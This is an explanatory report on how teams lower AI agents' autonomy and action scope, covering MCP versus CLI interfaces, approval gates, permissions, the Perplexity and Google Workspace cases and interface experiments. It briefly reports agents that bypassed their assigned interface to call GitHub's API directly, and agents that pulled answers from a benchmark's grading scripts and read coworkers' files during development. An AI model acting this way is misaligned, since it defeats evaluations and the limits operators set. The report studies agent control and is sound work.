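# Lowering the autonomy of AI agents after deployment: how teams do it, why, and what it achieves

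## What can be taken away from an agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and look after computer networks. Most engineering effort goes into letting agents do more, but some teams have deployed an agent and later reduced what it could decide or do. A deliberate reduction of this kind is a downgrade. Many changes look like downgrades but only save money or tidy the software, so it helps to know which parts of an agent a team can change and what each change does.

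The example used throughout is invented but ordinary. A shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools, which let it look up orders, issue refunds and send email. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents, partly because software can fetch an order history or pay a refund without a clerk.

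### One pass through the loop

A customer tells a shop that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The scaffolding, the software around the model, combines the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message into one text for the model. This text must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (word fragments). The model cannot access the order database directly, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. In this case, the call names the order lookup tool and gives the number 4417. The scaffolding runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: one kettle, €38, delivered three days ago.

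From that longer text, the model produces its next call, a refund of €38 on order 4417, and the payment system returns a confirmation. The model then makes another call to email the customer and writes a closing message instead of a further call, which ends the loop. If the refund had failed, the error message would have been added to the text too, and the model could have tried again with a different amount. Schluntz and Zhang add that developers commonly set a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

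In this loop, the model chose to look up the order before paying, and it chose to pay when it could have requested a photograph instead. The loop required neither step, and a team can take these decisions away from the model.

### Four ways to reach the refund system

The payment system has an API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests that other programs can make of it. One of these requests is a refund. The shop's developers can let the model compose API requests freely, usually by writing code, or they can wrap the refund request in a small function whose only inputs are the payment and the amount. *Create a refund*, a reference page from the payments company Stripe, lists an optional field that also reverses a related transfer of money, in proportion to the refund. The model can set that field if it writes the whole request, but not if it has only the two-input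 function.

A command-line interface (CLI) is a program that people operate by typing commands. Stripe's CLI turns a typed line, made up of a resource, an operation and parameters, into an API request. The shop's agent might enter `refunds create --order=4417 --amount=38` in a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Unless the team restricts it, the shell will also run any other command available on the machine.

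The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for presenting tools to models. A server in front of the refund system publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a schema for its inputs and usually a description in ordinary language. The agent's software fetches the list, shows it to the model and sends the model's chosen call to the server. MCP's maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", because the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. They recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call, but do not require it. In the version announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can also halt a call partway through and ask for something, such as a confirmation. The agent's software then repeats the call with the answer attached.

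In a fixed workflow, code sets the order of the steps and the branches between them, though a model may carry out individual steps. The shop's version might use a model to sort incoming messages into refund requests, questions and complaints. For a refund request, code looks up the order, checks that it was delivered less than 30 days ago and cost less than €50, pays the refund, and has a model write the email. The code still reaches the payment system through the API, but the model no longer chooses the next step, as it would with MCP, a CLI or a direct API. A scripted agent is a mixed design in which code fixes some of the steps and the model decides the rest.

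An agent can be unpredictable even when the commands it uses are deterministic. The refund command always gives the same result for the same input and account state, but the agent's decision about how to use it can vary. A model's output normally involves some random sampling, and a small change in the wording of a complaint can shift the choice. On Monday the agent refunds €38 for a cracked kettle. On Tuesday, after an angrier message about an identical kettle, it refunds a whole order worth €112, though both commands worked correctly. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a non-profit organisation's list of security risks, describes how such systems call the model repeatedly and feed earlier outputs into later calls, so an odd choice early on can affect everything after it. To treat like cases alike, the shop has to move the choice of command into code. The sorting step could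 still make a mistake, but it could only send the message down a branch that the developers wrote.

### Who approves, and what is possible

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and carries out without a person's approval. Action scope is the set of things it is able to do, with or without approval. Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulators and industry came to rely on. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, defined by the role left to the user. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To support this, it describes how an imaginary research agent would behave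 at each level with the same model, tools, computer and assignment.

They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which corresponds to action scope. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency but low autonomy.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five autonomy levels for regulated settings such as public administration and adds five levels of agency. The table applies both scales to the shop. An agent has a separate level on each scale, so it can be at level 2 on one and level 5 on the other.

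| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | The refund agent | Action scope: what the agent can reach | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: commands each sub-task | Fetches an order when a clerk asks | Only the text it receives | Drafts a reply to a pasted complaint |
| 2 | Collaborator: works back and forth with the agent | Drafts a reply that the clerk edits | Safe local tools, no outside systems | Checks a claim against a copy of the refund rules |
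| 3 | Consultant: confirms the direction | Proposes a refund over a replacement and asks the clerk | Reads outside systems | Looks up orders |
| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions | Prepares the refund and waits for a yes | Writes that are cheap to undo | Creates a pending refund |
| 5 | Observer: monitors | Pays while the clerk watches a log | Writes that are costly to undo | Pays the refund |

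The shop's agent, as described so far, stands at level 5 on both.

The autonomy scales need careful use. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request. In the shop that is the customer, who has an interest in approving every refund, so the approval that counts is a staff member's. Safin and Balta's examples, in which an official signs off, fit this case better. The top level also differs between the two papers. Feng and colleagues give the observer only activity logs and an emergency off-switch, whereas Safin and Balta's supervisor can intervene and reviews the exceptions. A bigger problem is that both scales measure how much a person is involved. A fixed workflow that pays refunds with nobody watching would still rank at level 5, although the model in it decides very little, so the level alone doesn't show what a team took from the model.

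Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, which approval does not change. A payment, for example, is no easier to recover because a clerk approved it. An action's place on the scale depends partly on a judgement of how hard it would be to undo. In one of their worked examples, an agent emails documents to departments of a public body. They class this as easy to undo because the recipients would notice a document sent to them by mistake. An email promising money to a customer is harder to take back.

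Safin and Balta also argue that the two scales constrain each other in practice. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so its action scope should shrink to what the model handles reliably. That range is wider for better models. Safin and Balta offer no measurements to support this design argument, and they describe their illustrative curves as qualitative.

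### The settings a team can change

Changing an agent's tool interface does not in itself reduce its freedom, though this is the change most easily mistaken for a reduction. Suppose the shop replaces its MCP server with a CLI that uses the same access key and permits the same three operations. The agent can decide and do exactly what it could before. The cost of running it may well differ, since tool descriptions take up room in the context window. Stripe's own server has general tools for reading and writing instead of one tool for every API method, which the company says avoids enlarging the context unnecessarily. A swap can also add freedom. Stripe's guide to that server, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, marks the creation of a refund with the note "Human confirmation". A team that moves refunds to a route without such a pause has raised its agent's autonomy, and if the new route is an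 open shell, it has widened the action scope too.

A team can instead fix the order of steps. The shop's code could run the lookup before the model sees the message, and offer the refund tool only once the lookup confirms that the order is genuine. The agent can still pay refunds, but it no longer decides whether to check the order first. If the team fixes every step this way, the agent becomes a fixed workflow.

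An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person agrees. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a set step every time, from escalation, where the agent stops when it judges that it should not continue. A shop uses a checkpoint if every refund waits for a clerk, and escalation if the agent refers only the complaints it finds unclear. Escalation therefore depends heavily on whether the model recognises an unclear complaint. Under either arrangement, approval can become a formality. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and a clerk who clicks yes two hundred times a day does little to limit the agent's autonomy.

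Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. The shop can remove the refund tool, cap refunds at €50, or have the tool create a pending refund that is paid only when someone releases it. A check inside the tool rejects a refund above the cap whatever the model produces, whereas a €500 refund remains possible if the cap is only an instruction to the model, which is why Safin and Balta consider limits in the tool more reliable than prompts. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, likewise advises developers to enforce permissions somewhere they control, and cites a GitHub set-up in which the MCP server only reads and a separate job with its own permissions writes. Stripe recommends that autonomous clients use agent keys with only the permissions they need.

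Finally, the team can stop the agent from running at all. Stripe's administrators can switch off MCP access for a whole team, with separate switches for real accounts and test environments. The shop could switch off its agent and have its clerks handle every complaint again.

Official and technical guidance divides the matter along similar lines. OWASP traces damage from excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, and the risk ranks third on its 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, names the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy among the factors that determine risk. The most exact version comes from a survey of agents in network and IT operations. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues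 (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write each level of authority *k* as

A<sub>k</sub> = (T<sub>k</sub><sup>read</sup>, T<sub>k</sub><sup>write</sup>, G<sub>k</sub>)

where the first two terms are the tools that read and the tools that change something, and G is the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass. The shop's agent starts with order lookup in the first set, refunds and email in the second, and nothing in the third. A clerk's mandatory approval adds an element to G. Removing the refund tool takes one from the write set. Replacing MCP with a CLI of equal reach changes none of the three. The notation does miss one thing: code that merely fixes the order of steps may leave all three sets as they were, even though the model now decides less.

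### Which changes count as downgrades

A change is a downgrade if the agent was in real use, the team made the change on purpose, and the agent can decide or do less afterwards. If a shop tests its agent on made-up orders and removes the refund tool before launch, that is ordinary development. If the payment system fails for an afternoon and the agent can't issue refunds, that isn't a downgrade either, because nobody chose it.

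Tight limits set from the start do not count either, because the team has withdrawn nothing. Such limits are common in the field that Bilal and colleagues surveyed. Of the 13 operational systems they examined, one was a read-only assistant, seven used tools to diagnose faults, and five could propose changes or carry them out within bounds. None showed independently assured broad closed-loop control, in which an agent keeps making changes and checking the results itself. Surveys like that of Pan and colleagues address how far production agents in general start under such limits.

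Teams also change approval gates to give agents more autonomy. In Safin and Balta's document example, an expert at first had to confirm each item before the agent sent it. As the classifier became more accurate, the team left that checkpoint out of the production system and had the agent refer only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement. Because oversight can change in either direction, a report that a team "changed its human oversight" does not show whether the agent gained or lost autonomy.

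The third condition requires comparing particular actions before and after the change. Safin and Balta point out that an extra tool increases agency only if it lets the agent accomplish something new for its task. Likewise, if the shop's agent has two tools that both pay refunds, deleting one takes nothing away. So when a company announces that it has dropped MCP, as the search company Perplexity did for internal use, we can't tell whether its agents lost anything without knowing what they could reach by the new route. A change can also reduce autonomy over one action while increasing it over another. The shop might require a clerk's approval for refunds and, in the same week, let the agent change delivery addresses unaided. That is a downgrade for refunds but an increase in both scope and autonomy for addresses, and a single verdict on the whole change would miss one of these effects.

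## Replacing tool protocols with command lines and direct APIs

Perplexity is the best-known case of a company dropping MCP. Denis Yarats, its chief technology officer, announced the change on 11 March 2026 at Ask 2026, the company's developer conference. According to Cerebras' *The Debate of MCP vs. CLI Centers on Speed* (2026), he said Perplexity was moving away from MCP and back to APIs and CLIs. The change applied to internal use, and the company kept a public MCP server for other people's agents.

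Intelligibberish's *Perplexity Ditches MCP* (2026) gives two reasons for the move: MCP took up too much of the context window, and authentication caused friction. Many developers had the same complaints. Zhang (2026) writes in *MCP Is Being Abandoned* that the audience barely reacted to the news but that it spread quickly on social media. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied "MCP sucks honestly" and described writing a CLI wrapper in 30 minutes to replace it.

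Published accounts disagree about how much context Perplexity was losing. *Perplexity Is Learning What I Learned Six Months Ago* (2026), a post by someone who runs a personal AI set-up on a MacBook, attributes a figure of 40–50% of the window to Yarats. *Perplexity's CTO Declared They're Leaving MCP* (2026) gives 72%, or 143,000 of 200,000 tokens. Both describe the same talk, so neither number can safely be attributed to Yarats. The complaint itself is well documented and concerns cost and convenience. Nobody reported Yarats saying that an agent had done something it shouldn't have.

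### What tool descriptions cost

An agent's software traditionally gives the model every tool definition at the start. If a company's connected servers offer 300 tools and each definition takes 250 tokens, the definitions fill 75,000 tokens, or 37.5% of a 200,000-token window, before the task is added. They stay in the text on every pass through the loop, so over 20 passes the model processes 1.5 million tokens of definitions, most of them for tools it never uses.

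At the same 250 tokens per tool, the talk's figure of 143,000 tokens would mean about 570 tools, and 40–50% of the window would mean 320 to 400. A company that connects many services could plausibly have either number, so we can't tell from this calculation which account is right. The share of the window that tools take up depends heavily on the number of tools and the size of the window. The 300 tools would take only 7.5% of a million-token window.

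Tool definitions take up far fewer tokens if the software loads them only when the model needs them. The model starts with a search tool, looks up "refund", receives the two or three matching definitions and then makes its call. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) reports that this kind of search cut the tokens used for definitions by 85% or more in the company's own tests, while the model still chose tools accurately. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built an MCP server with only two tools, one for searching its API and one for running code against it. The model writes a short script, the server runs it in an isolated environment, and only the result enters the context. The two tools cover about 2,500 API endpoints, which would need 625,000 tokens if each had its own 250-token definition.

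| How the model learns about its tools | Tokens for definitions | Share of a 200,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tools, all loaded at the start | 75,000 | 37.5% |
| 300 tools with search, at Anthropic's 85% saving | 11,250 | 5.6% |
| 26 broad tools at 250 tokens each | 6,500 | 3.3% |
| Cloudflare's two tools | about 1,000 | 0.5% |

A CLI achieves a similar result by an older method. *The MCP Abstraction Tax*, by Poehnelt, the main developer of the Google Workspace CLI, describes an agent using a program with more than 700 commands. The agent asks for the program's help text, finds the relevant service, requests the schema for one command and runs that command. Only the documentation it requests enters its context. Poehnelt objects that MCP has no such mechanism of its own. Some agent software can search for tools, but developers of MCP servers cannot count on it.

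That objection is about how the software loads tools, so it weakens as more of the software supports searching for them. But searching adds steps, and a model may not look for a tool it has never seen described. The code-search company Sourcegraph raised this doubt about systems that hide tools behind a search, and it applies equally to a CLI.

### The deleted MCP mode in the Google Workspace CLI

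The Google Workspace CLI, or `gws`, is an open-source command-line program for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Google's other office services. According to InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026), it builds its commands each time it runs by reading Google's machine-readable catalogue of its APIs, so a new API function becomes a new command without a software update. The program appears under Google's name on GitHub, but its maintainers say it is not an officially supported Google product.

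The project's changelog, *@googleworkspace/cli*, records that version 0.3.0 added an MCP mode, `gws mcp`, which offered Workspace APIs as structured tools to any compatible client. Version 0.5.0 introduced a compact mode, with one tool per service and another for finding out what each service could do. This reduced "200-400 tools to ~26", according to the maintainers' release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github googleworkspace/cli v0.5.0*. On 6 March 2026, two days after the launch, the maintainer Steve Bazyl deleted the entire MCP mode, including a 1,151-line server file.

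The maintainers said very little about why they deleted the server. Bazyl's commit message marks the removal as a breaking change (one that stops existing set-ups from working) but gives no reason. The note on compact mode shows that the maintainers knew about the context problem, but not that they deleted the server because of it.

Sakai, an outside developer, gives a fuller explanation in *Not Everything Needs MCP*. Sakai read about the command in the press, tried it, got an error and traced the deletion through the project's history. Sakai estimates that the full set of definitions took 40,000 to 100,000 tokens, or 200 to 250 per tool, and infers a basic mismatch between a very large API and a protocol that lists every tool at the start.

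The inference is reasonable, but compact mode is evidence against it, because the definitions of about 26 tools of ordinary size would have taken some 3% of the window. Sakai takes the deletion, a day after compact mode arrived, as a sign that compact mode had failed, but one day is a short trial. The work of maintaining the MCP mode may explain the deletion just as well. Sakai also counts at least seven bug fixes to that mode in its brief existence, covering ambiguous tool names, inconsistent schemas and an ignored login setting, and a small project could well have decided that a second interface wasn't worth the work. The CLI's main author, Poehnelt, wasn't opposed to the protocol either, and has written that MCP is worth the investment for a CLI that wraps a structured API, because the agent calls a typed function instead of composing a string of text.

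Later accounts present this inference as fact, including one by the developer of a replacement server, listed as Glama's *gws-mcp-server*, who says the maintainers removed the original because its hundreds of tools bloated the context. In June, three months after the MCP mode was deleted, InfoQ still described it as a current feature. Some users evidently wanted it back. Besides the replacement server, Drio's *MCP fork of Google Workspace CLI MCP server* lists a modified copy of the program, updated in May, that keeps an MCP server.

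### What the agents could do before and after

Deleting the MCP mode did not stop an agent with a shell from performing any Workspace operation. Poehnelt explains that the MCP server built its tool list from the same catalogue as the CLI's commands, so both offered the same operations. An agent that had been calling a Drive tool could run the equivalent command and get the same result. VentureBeat wrote at the launch that the CLI works within a company's existing permissions and administrator controls.

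By contrast, an agent that had only the MCP connection gains a wider action scope when its operator follows the maintainers' change and moves it to the CLI. Documentation hosted by Mintlify shows that an operator could start the server with `gws mcp -s drive`, which exposed only the Drive tools. An agent in a chat program without a shell could then work on files in Drive but could not access email. To use the CLI, that agent needs a shell. An unrestricted shell gives it access to the rest of the machine, including local files, and `gws` itself can reach every service that the login covers.

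An operator can restore part of the limit at login. Version 0.5.0 also let users choose permissions by service, so a login might cover only Drive. Google's servers enforce that choice whatever commands the agent runs, so it is a firmer barrier than a shortened tool list, but it doesn't restrict what else the agent can do in the shell.

Approval rules are also harder to write for a CLI. With separate MCP tools, listing files and deleting them have different names, so the agent's software can allow the first and require a person's approval for the second. With a CLI, the software has to interpret the typed command to tell them apart, and a general permission to run `gws` covers both. Compact mode, which saved context by merging tools, had the same weakness because a single Drive tool handled both reading and deleting.

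An agent lost this route to Workspace entirely if its operator stayed with a chat program that had no shell. It is hard to call that a downgrade, because the maintainers published a tool and did not run the agents that used it. They also did not judge that anyone's agent had too much freedom.

A less noticed change one release earlier came closer to lowering agents' autonomy. According to NewReleases' *github googleworkspace/cli v0.7.0*, the maintainers removed support for multiple accounts, impersonation and domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act for any user in an organisation. An agent set up that way could have worked in the mailboxes of a whole company, but after the update it could no longer do so through the CLI's own settings. The maintainers gave no reason for this removal either, and the features had been public for only a few days.

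Perplexity's case is harder to judge because the public accounts don't describe what its internal agents could access before or after the change. Both reported reasons are consistent with either a replacement that gave the agents the same access or a move to an open shell. There is no public account of an incident behind either company's change, and both most likely switched to save tokens and engineering effort.

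Some of the enthusiasm for CLIs comes from the extra freedom they give agents. Poehnelt's "abstraction tax" is the capability lost when a developer wraps an API in simple tools. In Poehnelt's example, a tool called `update_opportunity` changes one sales record, whereas the underlying API can update 50 records, recalculate their revenue formulas and reassign the related tasks. The simple tool limits the agent to what the tool's author anticipated. Poehnelt treats this limit as a drawback and describes direct use of the API as having maximum fidelity and the "lowest guardrails". A team worried about what its agent might do to 50 sales records would want the simple tool because of that limit.

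### Google's return to MCP

Google took less than seven weeks to announce a new MCP server, as a separate product, though Sakai had thought MCP unlikely to come back within six months. Kim (2026) presented the Workspace MCP server in preview on 22 April, in *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next ‘26*, and promised an official CLI. Both became generally available on 24 November, according to Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026). Google hosts the new MCP servers, whereas the deleted mode ran on the user's own machine. The company advertises user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls for both the servers and the CLI.

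Google will also require AI agents to use its MCP servers to reach Workspace. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes new terms that take effect on 1 February 2027 and apply to any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent". Scripts that involve no AI can keep using the existing APIs. Lane (2026), in *Google Workspace Now Requires Agents To Use MCP*, reports that Google emailed everyone with an active Workspace developer project.

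This will reduce the action scope of some agents. According to Smith's comparison, the public Gmail server lets an agent search and read mail, apply labels and create drafts, but not send, reply, forward or edit a draft it has made. The Drive server can create a file but cannot move, rename or share it. An assistant that now answers routine email through the Gmail API will still be able to draft an answer under the new terms, but a person will have to send it, so the agent loses both the ability to send and the autonomy that went with it. If the person asks for a revision, the agent will have to write a second draft and leave the first one behind.

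It was Google, as owner of the service, that chose the reduction, not the assistant's developer. The limits will not apply equally to everyone. Smith notes that the missing Gmail tools exist for approved partners, and that Anthropic's Workspace connector for Claude is advertised as able to send, reply to and forward email. Google has not said who qualifies. It is also somewhat unclear how far the rule extends. Smith reads it as requiring the MCP servers, whereas gabrielanhaia (2026), in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*, reads it as allowing either the servers or Google's CLI. On the second reading, the effect on an agent would depend on what that CLI permits.

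When it opened the preview in May, Google warned in *New* (2026), a post for Workspace developers, of API abuse and of agents unintentionally moving large amounts of data out of Workspace. It did not tie either risk to a particular incident.

### Why larger companies keep the protocol

Yarats reportedly gave authentication as a reason to leave MCP, while Anthropic, which created the protocol, gives it as a reason to stay. The two positions fit different settings. A developer working on a laptop has usually logged in to each service already, and the CLI finds the credentials in a file on disk, so another login procedure for an MCP server only adds work. An agent in the cloud that acts for thousands of customers has no such file. It needs separate credentials for each customer, and without a shared standard its developers must build the login for every service themselves. Musing's *MCP is dead,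 apparently* makes much the same point in response to the Perplexity news, arguing that the case against MCP sounds right only for someone connecting tools on their own machine.

Anthropic has an interest in MCP's success, but it calls CLIs fast and lightweight for local work and expects mature services to offer an API, a CLI and an MCP server together. It also advises against turning every API function into a tool, because in its experience a server works better with a few tools designed around what users want to do. An engineer quoted by the Agentic AI Foundation makes the same point about email, where copying the whole API would give the model hundreds of technically correct but confusing tools.

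The payments company Stripe has an internal MCP server, Toolshed, with nearly 500 tools for its own systems and the outside software it uses, according to a company description quoted by Sourcegraph. At 250 tokens each, the full set would fill 62.5% of a 200,000-token context window, so Stripe configures each agent to request only the tools relevant to its task. Its coding agents, called minions, start with a deliberately small set, and engineers can add themed groups of tools for their own minions.

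Stripe's minions have a high level of autonomy within a narrow scope of action: they call their tools without asking anyone, but Stripe limits what the calls can do. A separate security framework prevents destructive actions, and the minions run on development machines that have no access to real user data or production services and only restricted access to the internet. MCP gives Stripe one place to decide which agent receives which tools, but the isolation of the machines would protect production just as well if the minions used a CLI. Stripe had already isolated the machines for its human engineers before it built the minions, so the minions had this limit from the start.

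Other companies that Sourcegraph spoke to chose different degrees of control. One, with more than 2,000 developers, keeps an official registry of MCP servers and permits others, but monitors its devices for their use. Another, with just under 1,000, built a single entry point where agents search for the tools they need. A third, with more than 3,000, lets any team build and release its own servers. Sourcegraph reports that every large company it had talked to in the previous three months used MCP heavily. It sells to such companies and offers its own product through MCP, so its sample over-represents the protocol's users, much as the social media reaction over-represented individual developers.

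One of these customers also had a complaint about CLIs that was unrelated to control. Its agent was poor at using the command-line program for Jira, a system for tracking work, and did much better through MCP, where each tool came with a description and a list of its inputs. The customer suspected that the result depended on the program, since GitHub's CLI is far more widely used than Jira's and a model is more likely to know its commands. This is one team's recollection, without error rates, and the agent's early trouble may have come from its prompt as much as from the interface. Several research groups have since tried to separate these causes by changing only the interface and keeping the model and task the same.

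## What controlled comparisons of tool interfaces found

Three experiments published in August, September and October 2026 gave the same tasks to the same models through different interfaces. Their results disagree, probably in large part because not all of them kept the agent's action scope the same across interfaces.

### One software task in seven scaffoldings

Earlier estimates put the cost of MCP at 3 to 35 times that of a CLI, but each used a different scaffolding and workload. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed the task and varied the rest. The agent had to find an issue (a logged problem) in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch to a file, commit the change, open a pull request and report how many files a directory held. After each run, the researchers checked the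 branch, the patched file, the pull request and the file count, and they counted the run as complete only if all four were right.

The study used five models: two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and two open-weight models run on the researchers' own hardware. Five of the seven scaffoldings, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, support MCP. These ran the task once with GitHub's MCP server, which offers 44 tools, and once with GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. The other two, pi and Tau, do not support MCP and used only the command line. Not every scaffolding ran every model. The main data set has 46 runs, 40 of which completed the task.

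The scaffolding had by far the largest effect on input token use. The median completed run used 14,660 input tokens under pi and 288,808 under qwen-code, about 20 times as many. Among runs without MCP, Claude Code used the most, at 28 times pi's figure, though that number comes from only two completed runs. Pi and Tau completed all eight of their runs without MCP, so the task didn't require it. But both are minimal programs that differ from the others in many ways, so their low token use can't be attributed to the absence of MCP alone.

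The comparison between MCP and the CLI was inconclusive. In the 13 cases where the same model and scaffolding completed the task with both, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the CLI, with a median of 0.93. When the researchers repeated identical set-ups, the run with the most tokens typically used 1.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. Variation of this size could explain nine of the 13 ratios.

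Part of the spread may come from how the software loads tool definitions. Four scaffoldings sent all 44 definitions with every request, and their median completed MCP run used 216,986 tokens. Hermes, which fetched definitions only when the model requested them, used 70,836. This is consistent with the savings Anthropic reported for tool search, but one scaffolding is weak evidence.

Neither interface was more reliable. Three of 19 runs failed with each, and in a later set of repetitions 25 of 29 succeeded with each. The failed MCP runs cost more, accounting for 12.9% of spending on MCP runs, compared with 2.2% for the CLI. That difference depends on six failures and on which models were running at the time. It is also fragile, since the MCP figure was above 40% until the researchers found a misconfigured credential in one expensive set-up and repeated the run.

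### Agents that did not use the interface they were given

In a companion experiment that matters more for autonomy, Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents a similar task on a public repository before the main runs. They attached the MCP server in 21 runs and confirmed each time that it was connected. Only six runs used MCP tools exclusively. Six used only the shell, six used both, three called no tools, and four bypassed both interfaces and sent requests straight to GitHub's web API. These counts add up to 25, so some runs must belong to more than one group.

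The researchers then added an instruction that named the interface and told the agent to use it. They report that this made no material difference, but they give no separate counts for these runs.

The main experiment gave agents only one working route to GitHub in each run. The CLI runs had no MCP server. In the MCP runs, the server held its own GitHub credential and the agent's shell had none, so `gh` could not reach the repository. All 25 CLI runs with recorded tool calls kept to the command line, since they had no MCP tools to call. The MCP runs are a better test because those agents could still run shell commands. Of the 17 MCP runs with recorded calls, 11 used only MCP tools, three also used shell commands, one also used a built-in note-taking tool, and two never called an MCP tool.

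Attaching an MCP server therefore gave the agents in the companion experiment one more way to act without removing the existing ones. A team that "moved its agent to MCP" in this way would not have reduced the agent's action scope, regardless of the instructions in its prompt.

Telling an agent not to use a tool sometimes works. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) used the prompt to forbid Codex from using its built-in tool for patching files, because Codex had no switch to disable it. In the runs they audited, Codex used the tool to patch files 344 times without the restriction, and seven and four times in the two restricted set-ups. But obeying was easy, because Codex could make the same edits by running code. The instruction therefore did not limit what Codex could do to the files.

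### A shell against typed tools in office work

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, September 2026) compared five interfaces on two benchmarks that cover a much wider range of work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm with a chat system, a file store, a code repository, a project tracker and 17 coworkers. One of its 174 tasks is to screen CVs against hiring requirements from the chat. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted every task under every interface.

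Typed tools are functions with fixed names and inputs, like the shop's refund function. The researchers wrote 60 of them for TheAgentCompany and used the 20 that came with APEX-Agents. The first set-up offered only these tools, the second only a shell, and the third both. In the fourth, the agent had a shell and a folder where it could save its own scripts and reuse them in later tasks. In the fifth, the model wrote short programs that could call the typed tools, loop over them and combine their results. These programs ran in a restricted environment, so the model had no shell or other way to act.

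In the table, the first figure of each pair is for Opus 4.8 and the second is for GPT-5.5. The counts of calls and repeats cover both models on TheAgentCompany. A repeat is a call with exactly the same tool and inputs as an earlier call in the same task.

| Interface | Tasks fully solved, TheAgentCompany | Tasks fully solved, APEX-Agents | Mean tokens per task, TheAgentCompany | Median calls per task | Repeated calls |
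|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 24.1% / 25.3% | 24.2% / 23.3% | 945,000 / 465,000 | 14.0 | 16.2% |
| Shell and typed tools | 50.0% / 47.7% | 29.8% / 29.6% | 569,000 / 508,000 | 13.5 | 4.0% |
| Shell only | 50.6% / 47.7% | 30.0% / 28.3% | 264,000 / 377,000 | 12.8 | 0.3% |
| Shell with self-made tools | 47.7% / 45.4% | 28.3% / 29.2% | 249,000 / 436,000 | 14.2 | 0.3% |
| Programs over typed tools | 29.9% / 24.1% | 22.3% / 20.6% | 406,000 / 242,000 | 8.8 | 3.8% |

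Agents with a shell solved roughly twice as many tasks as agents with typed tools on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm. The shell helped much less on APEX-Agents, which tests professional analysis. On scores that give partial credit, the shell's advantage was 24.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference to either score, and neither did letting the agent build up its own tools.

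Agents with only typed tools repeated a far larger share of their calls than agents with a shell. This looks like a failure to make progress, but some of the gap probably comes from how calls are counted. Mak and colleagues point out that an agent with a shell can repeat an operation inside one command, which counts as a single call. Agents that wrote programs to call typed tools also made few calls, but only 65.2% of those calls succeeded on TheAgentCompany, compared with 92.1% for the shell.

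The agents with a shell had a wider action scope as well as a different interface. The typed tools covered the functions that the tasks called for, but the shell could also reach other parts of the services. During development, some agents with a shell extracted answers from the benchmark's grading scripts, which were in a public repository, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked network access to the repository and encrypted the coworkers' information, rather than relying on instructions to the agents, before making the runs they report.

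They apply the same division to safety controls, recommending the shell where a company can isolate the code that the agent runs, and programs over typed tools where security or compliance rules require a fixed list of permitted actions. In their tests, programs over typed tools scored 21.2 points below the shell on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points below it on APEX-Agents. A team that takes a shell away from an office agent should probably expect it to finish less work, at least until someone writes the missing tools. The experiment doesn't show how much safer the restriction would make the agent.

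### The same actions in two forms

In October, Shi, Pang and Li (*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, 2026) removed the difference in what a model could do through each interface. At each step of a task, their software makes a single list of the possible actions and the inputs each one accepts, and presents it to the model as either MCP tools or CLI commands.

To walk to a desk in a simulated house, an agent using MCP produces a structured call that names the tool `alfworld__go` and gives `desk 1` as the destination. An agent using the CLI writes `bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'`. The software converts either version into the same internal action, applies the same checks and runs the same command, "go to desk 1". The researchers tested that this conversion left actions unchanged under both interfaces. Their CLI accepts only registered commands and provides no open shell,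 so the agent has the same autonomy and action scope either way.

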